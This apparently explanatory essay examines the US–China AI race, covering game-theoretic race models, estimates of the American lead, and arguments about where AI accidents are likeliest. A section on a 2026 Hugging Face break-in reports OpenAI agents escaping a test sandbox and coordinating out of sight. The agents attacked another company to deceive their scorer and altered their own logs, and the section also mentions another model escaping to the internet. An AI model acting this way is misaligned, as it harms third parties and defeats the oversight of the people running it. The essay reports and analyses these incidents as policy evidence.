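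The claim that the American lead left room for regulation can hold even if regulation slows American laboratories, as long as the lead is large enough. How long the lead would last depends on its size and on how much the rules slow development. If American rules slowed American laboratories by a tenth while Chinese laboratories kept up the old American pace, the lead would shrink by 1.2 months a year, so a two-year lead would last 20 years. If the rules halved American speed, the same lead would last only four years.

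Toner, Xiao and Ding had another reason to think the margin was wide. They compared China to a slower cyclist coasting in the leaders' slipstream, who would lose speed if the leaders did. If Chinese progress fell to half its usual rate whenever American progress stopped, a two-year lead could cover a four-year halt. The figure of half is only an illustration, since nobody had measured the effect, but any slowdown in China would make the lead last longer.

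### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled how a lead lets a team take more precautions. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

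A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ, and winning is then worth at most *s* − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader succeeds with probability *s*. The second team has no reason to cut corners as long as *s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. In equilibrium, where no team gains by changing its choice, the leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/*e*, or at 1 if Δ/*e* is larger than 1.

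| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

These percentages illustrate how enmity affects safety and are not forecasts. At maximum enmity, the leader slows down for safety by exactly the size of its lead. With less enmity it can slow down by more than its lead, because the rival would rather lose to a careful winner than win recklessly.

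In the model, a lead of 1 equals the whole advantage a team could gain by dropping every precaution, so whether a lead is large depends on how long safety takes. If full precautions take a year, a two-year lead allows total safety at any level of enmity. An eight-month lead is then two-thirds on the model's scale, which at maximum enmity leaves a one-in-three chance of disaster. If full precautions take only a month, even an eight-month lead is more than enough. Nobody knew in 2023 how long it would take to make a frontier model safe, which left a large gap in any argument based on the size of the lead.

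The model also points to a problem the essay did not address, which is that the leading laboratories were all competing with one another in 2023. Δ is the first team's lead over the second, so a company two years ahead of China but two months ahead of an American competitor has a lead of only two months. The national lead provides a safety margin only if something stops American companies from using it up in competition with each other. A rule that binds all of them would do that, which is a better argument for regulation than the claim that regulation would do little harm to the American lead.

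#### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that teams in their model take the most care when none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. For two teams with maximum enmity, each with a capability drawn at random between 0 and 2, their formulas give a zero chance of disaster if neither team knows either capability, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if both know both. Teams that know they are nearly level have the most to gain from skimping on safety.

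However, if enmity is low and cutting corners gives a large advantage, a race can be safer when teams know each other's positions than when each knows only its own. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) relaxes the assumption that the team with the higher score always wins. When luck also affects the outcome, rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, and this benefit usually outweighs the danger that they will learn they are close. Shared knowledge is then safer than private knowledge, except in races where a small advantage nearly guarantees victory.

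Misjudging the lead is different from not knowing its size. By the same formula, a leader that is 0.8 ahead but believes it is only 0.2 ahead will take a quarter of the precautions its lead allows. The United States similarly underestimated its lead over the Soviet Union during the supposed bomber gap of the 1950s. A leader that overestimates its lead may take more precautions than the lead allows.

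#### When a larger lead is more dangerous

In the 2013 model, only the winner can cause a disaster, so a larger lead never makes the world less safe. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) dropped that assumption. In its model, two states learn about a technology over time, and in each period either can deploy what it has or wait until it understands the technology better. A state that is behind can also deploy early and cause a disaster that harms both.

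A large gap is safer than a close race if enmity is moderate, or if the state that is behind has little hope of winning even by taking risks. When enmity is high and the laggard's inferior technology might still win, the laggard gambles. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner near the end of a race who is too far back to win fairly but close enough to win by cutting across the course. The leader may also take more risks, to finish before the laggard causes a disaster. In this situation, the risk falls if the laggard catches up, because it can get the same performance more safely.

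In 2023, Toner, Xiao and Ding described a China too far behind for such a gamble to succeed. If they were right, the American lead made the situation safer, and trying to extend it might have kept it safer. A China several months behind, with capable models and a hostile relationship with Washington, looks more like the dangerous laggard.

Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can backfire. In one example, with enmity at 0.3, the laggard holds back if its best technology carries an 18 percent risk of disaster when deployed. If research lowers that risk to 16 percent, both states deploy their best technology at every stage, and the overall danger rises. The effect disappears once the technology is safe enough, but time spent on safety provides less protection if the results only encourage everyone to deploy sooner.

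### Copying, theft and open release

Most of the objections to relying on the lead concern how quickly a follower can close it. In their essay, Toner, Xiao and Ding took China's dependence on foreign research as a sign of weakness, but it also gives critics some support, because copying is cheaper and faster than discovery. A laboratory that only imitates will catch up if the leader pauses, but it will not pass the leader because it will have nothing left to copy. Its usual lag is the time that copying takes. That time can fall without any change in American policy, so Washington could not count on keeping the two or three years it had in 2023 until it chose to use them.

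Theft, the danger Matheny had raised with the senators in April, can shorten the lead at once. The thief would still need chips and engineers to build the next model, so stealing a model would erase the lead in what a country can use today but only part of the lead in what it can build next year. Stafford and colleagues also noted that a leader that expects to lose a temporary advantage has a reason to exploit it quickly rather than give up some of it for safety.

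A follower can also learn from a model without stealing it. The US government has accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale distillation", according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Distillation means training one model to imitate another, and the training can use the answers that a public product gives its users. An American laboratory can slow this by restricting access, but it loses customers by doing so.

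When American companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can download, run and alter the model, and Chinese laboratories can build on it. By 2026 Chinese companies themselves led in these open-weight models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months.

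For the risk of misuse, how soon a comparable model becomes free to download matters more than which country developed it, because a lead over China gives little protection against a terrorist who can use the Chinese model. If an American laboratory holds back a model that could help someone build a weapon, and a comparable one is free to download four months later, the delay has protected the public for only four months, unless defenders used the time to prepare.

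Not all of these objections favor less regulation. A rule requiring better security against theft would slow American laboratories slightly but lengthen their lead. The objections are, however, strong reasons not to assume that a lead measured in one year will still be available in the next.

### DeepSeek

The Chinese startup DeepSeek tested the American lead on January 20, 2025, when it released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. R1 was open-weight and cheaper to use than comparable American models, and its release upset stock markets around the world. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI later wrote that keen analysts had been watching DeepSeek but that the broader American debate "did not see the lab's success coming".

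R1 scored 139.3 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. That put it behind OpenAI's o1 but ahead of o1-mini. In Epoch's data on the frontier, o1-mini, released in September 2024, scored 136.6, and o1, released that December, scored 142.7.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 lists three ways to turn such scores into a lag. Counting from the nearest American model that scored below R1 puts R1 a little over four months behind. Counting from the nearest one above gives about one month, though R1 had not quite matched that model. The third way is to fit a smooth line to the American scores, and a straight line between o1-mini and o1 puts R1 about three months behind. The scores also have a margin of error, and the ranges for R1 and o1 overlap slightly.

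Even an estimate of one to four months may understate how far DeepSeek was behind, because OpenAI had a better model that it had not yet released. Epoch AI gives o3, which scored 146.8, a publication date of December 20, 2024, a month before R1 came out, but OpenAI did not release o3 until April 2025. Comparing released models leaves out those that laboratories are still testing, which may matter more in a race between states.

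R1 weakened the essay's reasoning about China's limits more than its advice. Chinese censorship, regulation and a shortage of compute had not kept DeepSeek from the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a fifth of the computation used for GPT-4 two years earlier, yet R1 scored far higher. The claim about dependence held up better, because OpenAI had released the first reasoning models four months before R1. Toner, Xiao and Ding had acknowledged that Chinese developers "may yet turn a corner".

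The estimate of the gap now looks too long even for the time it was made. By Epoch AI's count, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. The researchers who spoke to Toner, Xiao and Ding may have been estimating how long ago the Americans had models like China's. But a safety margin depends on how soon China will match today's best American model, which takes less time if China is catching up.

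The United States still led throughout the period, and American developers built every model at the frontier of the index since 2023. A fourteen-month lead would have been enough for a six-month pause, so the essay's judgment that Washington had room to regulate in 2023 holds even though its estimate was wrong.

### Why the estimates of 2026 disagree

By the spring of 2026, respectable estimates of the American lead ranged from almost nothing to about eight months. The performance gap had "effectively closed", according to Stanford's AI Index report, with Anthropic's best model only 2.7 percent ahead in March (Business Today, 2026). On May 1 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's office for testing AI models, estimated that DeepSeek's new V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026).

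CAISI used a method from school examinations, treating each model as a student and each task as an exam question, to estimate the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulty together. The comparison over time covered 35 models and 16 standard tests, or benchmarks. CAISI gave equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and fitted trend lines to the best American and Chinese models. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times DeepSeek's.

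DeepSeek's own report put the gap at about two months, with V4 roughly matching American models from early 2026 on tests the company had chosen. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some private ones. On these tests, V4 performed like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. Private tests are usually the better guide, because developers can tune a model to a public test and its questions can leak into training data. CAISI works for a government with a stake in the answer, but it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

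The choice of tasks matters as much as the secrecy of the questions. V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent on one mathematics competition, but when CAISI asked them to rewrite software in another programming language, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. An easy test hides the difference between two strong models because both get nearly everything right. An average over such tests can show a gap of a few percent even when the better model is far ahead on harder tasks.

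This also makes the percentages hard to compare. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence, citing the LiveBench ranking, found a gap of 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3 percent in October and called it the lowest on record. These figures and Stanford's probably measure different things, because as a single series they would show the gap tripling between March and May and then shrinking by two-thirds by October.

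Kimi K3, which the Beijing startup Moonshot released on July 16, shows how much a model's standing can depend on the test. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that it tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Arena, a site that ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, placed it "significantly below" the most recent frontier models with strong hacking skills. The hacking tests are more informative about catastrophic risk than the Arena ranking.

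The size of the American lead also depends on when it is measured. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, ranked K3 third in the world in July. ABC News reported that K3 had fallen to ninth by mid-September because several American companies had released new models. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap "narrow and fragile".

Even estimates in months depend on how index points are converted into time. Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by four months, which corresponded to eight points on its index. At 14 points a year, the frontier's pace since September 2024 by Epoch AI's measure, eight points would equal nearly seven months, close to CAISI's estimate of eight. The four-month and seven-month figures differ either because the frontier had sped up by 2026 or because releases were unevenly timed.

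CAISI's figure is the better measure of a safety margin because its private tests and hard tasks come closer to the abilities that policymakers fear. However, it covers only released models in one spring, and the gap kept changing. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months, citing export controls, China's still-maturing chip technology and a crackdown on distillation.

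The eight-month lead that CAISI estimates leaves much less room for a slowdown than the lead of 2023 did. The six-month halt proposed in the pause letter would use three-quarters of those eight months. It would have used at most a quarter of the lead that Toner, Xiao and Ding described, and less than half of Epoch AI's 14 months. A proposal like Amodei's, which ties caution to the size of the lead, therefore now leaves little time to slow down.

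Most regulation requires less than a halt. If a law required a month of outside testing before each release, every American model would reach the public a month later, but the laboratory could train the next model in the meantime. The delays would not add up, and one month is shorter than even the four-month estimate of the American lead. A law that restricted training would be harder to fit within that lead, because each delay would also push back later models.

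## The claim that a Chinese AI accident was the greater danger

Most participants in the debate assumed that caution about AI would put the United States at some disadvantage in its competition with China, but they disagreed about how much. Two CNAS researchers, Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, thought that concerns about catastrophe and competition supported the same policies. In *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), they argued that the danger of AI accidents was most severe in China. If they were right, anyone who feared a catastrophe should want to watch and constrain Chinese laboratories, as people who feared losing the lead already did. Foreign Affairs published the essay on May 30, the day the Center for AI Safety released its statement about extinction. Drexel and Kelley set superhuman AI aside and dealt with accidents that engineers might cause in the near term.

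### From Chernobyl to Wuhan

The essay opens with Chernobyl. The worst nuclear catastrophe of the Cold War happened at this obscure Ukrainian power station in 1986, while people feared the arms race. A flawed reactor design and a series of operator mistakes released 400 times the radiation of the Hiroshima bomb, and Soviet officials then mishandled the crisis. Drexel and Kelley thought AI could follow the same course. An engineer might accidentally help create a deadly pathogen or disable an electrical grid while governments worried about autonomous weapons.

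Their first reason for thinking this most likely in China was censorship. After a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in Ohio in February 2023, state legislators were working on new safety rules within months. In China, they argued, the state suppresses news of such accidents, so the public can't demand change and companies have little reason to be careful. They called the result "disaster amnesia". Even scandals that became public, such as the poisoned infant formula of 2008 and the high-speed train collision near Wenzhou in 2011, led to scapegoating and promises of reform but had limited effects on safety.

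They added that a country trying to overtake a rival usually accepts more risk than the leader does, and China had set a goal of becoming the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. As an example of the resulting attitude, they cited He Jiankui, a scientist who secretly edited the genes of human embryos. He expected praise when the news came out in 2018 and at first received it, but protests from abroad made the government reverse its position.

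The last premise is that Chinese officials hide bad news because reporting it would risk their careers, so a containable problem grows. The government covered up the SARS outbreak of 2002 for about four months, and the virus infected more than 8,000 people and killed 774. Beijing then spent $850 million on public health systems meant to prevent a repeat. Even so, seven million people left Wuhan in January 2020 before the government acknowledged that COVID-19 spread between humans.

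This premise is the best supported, because the essay documents several cover-ups over decades and gives a plausible motive for them. It applies best to harms that spread over weeks, such as an engineered virus, where an early warning saves lives. It matters less for events like the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms temporarily wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value in minutes and nobody had time to conceal anything.

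The evidence that accidents are more likely to start in China is weaker. A list of Chinese disasters does not show how often comparable ones happen elsewhere, and none of those listed involved AI. The essay's three examples of what AI or automated attacks can do are the flash crash, an experiment in which drug researchers used AI to design 40,000 potential biochemical weapons in under six hours, and NotPetya, a Russian cyberattack on Ukraine in 2017 that spread to computers around the world. None of the three was Chinese, and Drexel and Kelley acknowledged that China's pursuit of AI had not yet produced a crisis.

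### What the optimism survey asked

The essay argues that Chinese society takes the dangers lightly, citing a survey in which nearly four out of five Chinese respondents, but only 35 percent of Americans, thought the benefits of AI outweighed its risks. The survey, Ipsos' *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022), covered 19,504 online adults in 28 countries. In the Chinese sample, 78 percent agreed with the statement that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks".

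The Ipsos statement referred to the "drawbacks" of products, a much milder phrase than the "risks" of AI. Someone who finds a translation app more useful than annoying could agree with it and still want laboratories to be careful with powerful models. Ipsos also conducted the survey in November and December 2021, a year before ChatGPT, and cautioned that its Chinese respondents tended to be more urban, educated or affluent than the general population.

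Disaster amnesia does not explain the pattern of answers well either. Agreement was almost as high in Saudi Arabia (76 percent), India (71) and Peru (70), though the press in India and Peru is far freer than China's to report a disaster. In Russia, where the state also restricts the press, 53 percent agreed, one point above the average. Agreement was lowest in France, Canada and the Netherlands, all a little below the United States. In *Opinions about AI vary depending on countries' level of economic development*, Ipsos linked the differences to income, which fits these figures better. The essay offers a version of this explanation in noting that China escaped poverty during a period of fast technological progress.

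Other answers in the survey support Drexel and Kelley's argument somewhat more. Only 30 percent of Chinese respondents said that AI products made them nervous, compared with 52 percent of Americans. But 53 percent of Indians were nervous too, so a public can be both enthusiastic and worried. The survey measured the views of the public rather than those of the people who build AI. The essay mentions surveys suggesting that engineers in American laboratories were more safety-conscious than the American public, but it cites no such survey from China.

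Kelley gave the survey figures less weight in *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, which Joe Webster of the Atlantic Council published in the newsletter China-Russia Report. She said that optimism alone did not make China more dangerous, and that she was worried about the causes of that optimism, including a "loose safety culture". Safety culture means the habits and incentives that determine how seriously an organization takes danger. By her reasoning, the survey is at most a symptom, and the argument that China is more dangerous rests on its history of industrial accidents and cover-ups.

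### Carelessness and capability

In the same interview, Drexel sorted the dangers of AI into three kinds:

- *New capabilities.* AI might help people create more sophisticated biological weapons or break the defenses of critical computer systems. Drexel also included China's use of AI to monitor and control its population.
- *Technical failures.* A system does something its users did not intend, as when a weapon mistakes a school for a bunker or a self-driving car fails to recognize a pedestrian.
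- *Integration into complex systems.* People come to depend on AI in finance, weapons or infrastructure before they understand how it interacts with everything else there.

China's position differs by type of risk. Dangerous new capabilities appear first in the most advanced models, which in 2023 were in the United States. Technical failures depend on how carefully engineers test a system and where they use it, so a country with ordinary technology can have many of them if its engineers are careless. Risks from integration depend on how quickly a society adopts AI, and the Ipsos survey is more relevant here than it was to safety culture. Seventy-three percent of Chinese respondents said that AI products had profoundly changed their daily lives in the previous three to five years, compared with 36 percent of Americans.

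The Chernobyl analogy works best for integration and technical failure. The plant was an ordinary power station, far from the most advanced nuclear technology of its day, yet it caused the worst nuclear accident. But any large reactor contains enough radioactive material for a disaster, while it was much less clear that an AI model weaker than GPT-4 could cause one, however carelessly someone used it.

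Less careful Chinese laboratories could pose the greater total risk even if they lagged behind American ones. Suppose that only models above a certain capability level can cause a catastrophe, that China reaches that level *L* months after the United States, and that each month of working with such models is *k* times as risky in China. The accumulated risk from Chinese laboratories then overtakes the American total *kL*/(*k* − 1) months after the first American model crosses the threshold.

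| How much riskier each month is in China (*k*) | Chinese lag (*L*) | Months until the Chinese total is larger |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 48 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 24 | 36 |
| 3 | 8 | 12 |

Nobody has measured *k*, so the numbers only illustrate the trade-off. With the two-year lag that Toner, Xiao and Ding's sources described in 2023, China would have to be far more careless than the United States to be the greater danger within a few years. With the eight-month lag that CAISI estimated in 2026, the same carelessness matters much sooner. The calculation also favors Drexel and Kelley's claim, because it treats every model above the threshold as equally dangerous. If danger keeps rising with capability, the leader always has the most dangerous models.

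Drexel and Kelley anticipated the objection that China was behind in AI. They replied that advanced models are easy to steal, copy or clone and to strip of their safety features, and that tinkering can bring out abilities the developers did not foresee. For instance, someone might combine several models to plan and carry out chemical experiments. They thought Chinese companies were especially good at adapting other people's inventions.

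This is a fair reply, but it changes where the danger comes from. If the worst Chinese accident would involve a copied American model, better security at American laboratories would prevent it, as Matheny had told the Senate in April. Terrorists and criminals can also tinker with a stolen model, whatever their country's safety culture.

### The advice

Drexel and Kelley wanted industry and government to restrict the flow of easily weaponized AI research to China, and wanted American diplomats to promote global safety standards. They also proposed that the United States monitor advanced laboratories around the world, as it already monitored Chinese biological laboratories, nuclear reactors and space operations, and prepare contingency plans for accidents that cross borders. In the interview, Drexel also recommended limiting China's access to the most dangerous capabilities, including through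 the existing chip restrictions. The essay advised American companies and the government to strengthen their own safety work too, since a country pioneering new capabilities "confronts a high risk of costly failures".

That last piece of advice is easy to overlook, and it makes the essay's two concerns fit together less neatly. Watching Chinese laboratories places no burden on American developers, but making American laboratories safer may slow them down, and the essay does not explain how much delay would be worthwhile. Someone who read only the headline could conclude that the United States just had to stay ahead of China and monitor it.

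A year earlier, a CNAS commentary (2022) had described AI as "profoundly fragile" even under ideal conditions and called on Washington and Beijing together to reduce the threat of accidents. It treated this fragility as a property of the technology that laboratories in both countries would have to deal with. Drexel and Kelley did not deny that, but they saw the political system around the technology as the main cause of danger.

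### Chinese rules and Chinese worries in 2023

China already had binding rules on some uses of AI, which were hard to reconcile with the picture of a country racing ahead without restraint. Asia Society's *Picking the Rose, Leaving the Thorn*, from the spring of 2023, examined two sets of these rules, neither of which had a comparable counterpart in the United States. Rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, forbid companies to use algorithms to manipulate users or register fake accounts. Rules on deepfakes, in force since January 2023, require conspicuous labels, ethics reviews, a channel for complaints, and the consent of anyone whose face or voice a user alters.

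Drexel and Kelley replied that much of this legislation aims only to keep companies obedient to the government, keep them competitive with Western ones, and suppress information that threatens the regime. The text of the rules partly supports this. Both sets require companies to promote "Core Socialist Values", and the "rumors" that companies must dispel can in practice include accurate history. Labels on deepfakes would not prevent a laboratory accident either. But the rules show that Beijing was able and willing to impose costly duties on its technology companies, which a government must be to regulate more serious dangers.

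Carnegie's Matt Sheehan (2023) studied how China made its AI rules in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, and thought other countries could learn from them. In an adapted version of the paper, he described a common American argument for ignoring the regulations, that Xi Jinping and the Communist Party can disregard their own rules whenever they like. That is true of the Party, but private laboratories still have to follow the rules, and the accidents Drexel and Kelley feared would begin in laboratories.

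Some Chinese researchers worried about more than deepfakes. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise working on AI safety, published a report of about 160 pages that October, and a forum post titled *New report on the state of AI safety in China* reproduced its summary. The report covered Chinese regulation, diplomacy and technical safety research, which it said foreigners knew little about. The same autumn, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4* described a dialogue in which Chinese and Western scientists agreed on the risks of frontier models. It also reported that China had completed new ethics rules, which, unlike the deepfake labeling rules, required reviews during the research and development of certain AI applications.

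Drexel and Kelley did not claim that there were no such people. In the interview, Drexel cited Jeffrey Ding's round-up of Chinese writing on AI safety from before ChatGPT, and judged the writers "somewhat peripheral". A few Chinese nationals had signed the pause letter and the statement on extinction, but Drexel thought it unclear whether they influenced anyone. Kelley asked whether Beijing's support for international standards was all for show, and recalled that the authorities had harassed and detained doctors who warned about COVID-19.

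This was a reasonable judgment in mid-2023. A long report can show that researchers are writing about safety without showing that anyone who runs a laboratory listens to them. But Ding later became more positive, telling Sixth Tone that China had made "substantial progress" on the risks of more powerful systems, with momentum coming from policy and from researchers at institutions such as Peking and Tsinghua universities.

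The concern then slowly reached higher levels of government. In August 2024, *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan 2024) found that safety had become a higher priority for Beijing, though it was still closely linked to competition. At a major Chinese internet conference in late 2025, experts discussed frontier risks, but official accounts of the main sessions did not mention AI safety. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* concluded that the top leadership was not yet driving the discussion. In September 2026, the government's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 explicitly added the risk of losing control of AI.

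### Drexel in 2025

Drexel returned to the subject in April 2025 with CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry*, which compares AI to nuclear weapons and spaceflight. The report acknowledges China's regulations but concludes that the country's "deficient safety culture" is still probably the greatest source of catastrophic risk. Drexel therefore took a more competitive position than in 2023, arguing that getting other countries to adopt American AI might do more for safety than limited diplomatic agreements with Beijing.

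By 2025 Drexel had also changed his mind about how American officials should talk about AI. The 2023 essay had called for putting the risk of a Chinese catastrophe at the top of the agenda. He now thought Washington's emphasis on catastrophe was counterproductive, because developing countries suspected that safety rules would keep them from using the technology, and China encouraged the suspicion. The report recommends that the United States present a hopeful vision of AI to other countries, focus less on risks, and pursue norms on AI safety more discreetly.

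Selling American AI abroad could reduce accidents that come from integration, since a hospital or power company that buys a more reliable system is less likely to suffer a failure. It would have little effect inside Chinese laboratories, whose safety culture troubled Drexel. Drexel also recommended extending the American lead as far as possible, arguing that near-equality with an uncooperative China would start a race to the bottom. A longer lead would delay the arrival of dangerous models in China, but American laboratories would handle them first and for longer.

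### Safety practice at Chinese laboratories

By 2026 there was more direct evidence about Chinese developers, and much of it supported Drexel and Kelley. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026, which found that developers had published a safety report with only 3.6 percent of them, or about 31. The article describes Chinese companies as starting to depart from that record. A company can test a model without publishing the results, so the figure measures openness more directly than care. But outsiders can't check unpublished tests, and secrecy about failures was central to the 2023 argument.

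In the following weeks, several companies took further safety measures. Tencent published an 81-page account of its Hy4 model with independent evaluations of frontier risks, the first from a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek paid an outside party to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control, and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Zhipu (Z.ai) carried out security reviews before releasing the weights of GLM 5.3 in stages, and Alibaba kept the more powerful version of its newest model closed. These steps are recent and voluntary and may not last, but they are hard to reconcile with Kelley's description of a country "sprinting with total abandon".

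Thorbecke suggests that Chinese leaders, who are preoccupied with control, have little reason to tolerate machines that might threaten the Party's hold on power, a motive the 2023 essay left out. This preoccupation leads officials to hide accidents, but it could also lead them to prevent accidents. It would probably work better against a visibly disobedient AI system than against a less obvious flaw that a local official has reason not to report.

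### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious AI accident on record by the autumn of 2026 involved an American developer and an American victim. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which alarmed Amodei. The agents were running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. Axios reported that OpenAI acknowledged on July 21 that its models were responsible.

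The test was ExploitGym, a set of problems that measures how well a model can exploit real software flaws. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes what two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, found in the records. About 1,200 agents had turned an OpenAI file-sharing system into a message board and exchanged 70,000 messages. They quickly found a way to answer any problem without solving it as intended, but their recorded reasoning shows that they expected the automated scorer to notice. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Some altered the logs of their own actions.

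OpenAI's monitoring did not alert the researchers running the test. The attack peaked between July 11 and 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until July 20.

The accident counts against the claim that China was the most likely place for one to start. The agents needed exceptional hacking ability, which the best American models had first. OpenAI had given them far more computing time than its customers get and had run them without the safeguards it uses for public products. So an American company had both the most advanced capability and the kind of lapse that Drexel and Kelley expected in China. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* notes that Anthropic's Claude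 Mythos Preview had also broken out of its test environment and reached the internet, as Anthropic disclosed in April 2026.

One incident can't establish which country is more careless, and Drexel and Kelley would point out that the public record is biased. If China hides its accidents, most of the known ones will be American even if Chinese accidents are more frequent. That makes their claim hard to refute, but a lack of known Chinese accidents isn't evidence for it. An attack on a foreign company would be hard to hide, because the victim could report it, as Hugging Face did.

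The aftermath fits the essay better. Within seven weeks of the attack, OpenAI published a 37-page account, and METR and Redwood published a 91-page analysis, for which OpenAI gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts. China, by contrast, concealed SARS for four months. But OpenAI asked the two groups to examine only July 7 to 13, although the activity that led to the attack began in May. It also did not publish the instructions it had given the agents.

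Hugging Face's investigation also complicated the idea of sorting risk by country. Its staff first tried American models, but the safeguards blocked them from submitting the attack code they needed to analyze, so they used a Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM 5.2. A ban on Chinese models would have deprived an American company of a useful defense. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, argued from this incident that policymakers should stop judging models as good or bad by national origin.

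ChinaTalk later concluded that Hugging Face had used the Chinese model mostly to investigate the attack, and probably not to stop it while it was in progress. The model was useful because Hugging Face could run it on its own machines, where no provider could refuse a request. An attacker would value it for the same reason. Sherman is still right that a model's country of origin was a poor guide to whether it would help.

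Chinese state media used the episode to make the 2023 argument against the United States. They promoted hashtags about OpenAI losing control of its model and about Hugging Face turning to a Chinese one. At the end of August, a commentary channel of the state broadcaster called Anthropic's confidence in its own safety standards an "American disease". The accident was better evidence of American carelessness than Drexel and Kelley had of Chinese carelessness in AI, but the state media were also generalizing from a rival's failure.

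The break-in also gives reason to doubt how well Chinese laboratories could be monitored. OpenAI owned the computers, had the agents' written reasoning and employed the people running the test, yet it took a week to discover what its agents had done. An American intelligence agency watching a Chinese laboratory from outside would have much less information. It might learn that the laboratory was training a large model or ignoring obvious precautions, but it would be unlikely to detect an accident of this kind before the victims did.

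## Is safety a competitive advantage?

Several people who testified or wrote in 2023 denied that safety would put the United States at a disadvantage in its competition with China. In *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) told the House Science Committee on June 22 that the country could make safety "a differentiator" for its AI industry. Members of both parties liked the idea. Frank Lucas, the Oklahoma Republican who chaired the committee, said that AI could progress without compromising safety, and that building American values into the technology was central to competitiveness. The House Science Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records that Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, linked trust in AI to continued American leadership.

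The idea combines four claims, and it is possible to accept one of them and reject the rest.

- Reliable systems fight better.
- People adopt systems faster when they trust them.
- Visible guardrails, here meaning rules on testing and use that other governments can see, win allies and shape world standards.
- Secure laboratories are harder to steal from.

Speakers often did not distinguish between making sure people understood how AI systems work and preventing their misuse. When Manchin opened the April hearing on military AI, he said the Pentagon's systems had to be more "secure and trusted" than commercial ones, by which he meant both.

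### Reliable systems fight better

Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense, said that "unsafe systems are ineffective systems" when she presented the Pentagon's new AI strategy on November 2, 2023, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Releases AI Adoption Strategy*. Safety here means reliability. A commander can't plan around a weapon whose behavior is unpredictable, and a weapon that hits the wrong target wastes a shot and may kill the people it was supposed to protect.

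Michèle Flournoy, the Pentagon's under secretary for policy from 2009 to 2012, wrote about the same concern that October in the *Foreign Affairs* article *AI Is Already at War* (Flournoy, 2023). She describes a practice raid in which soldiers tossed a small AI-piloted drone through a window. It flew from room to room and sent video to the commander, so the team went in knowing which rooms were empty and where its target was. Flournoy, who had advised the drone's maker, used the story to illustrate how useful AI could be. But soldiers who rely on a drone that has missed an occupied room may be worse off than soldiers with no drone.

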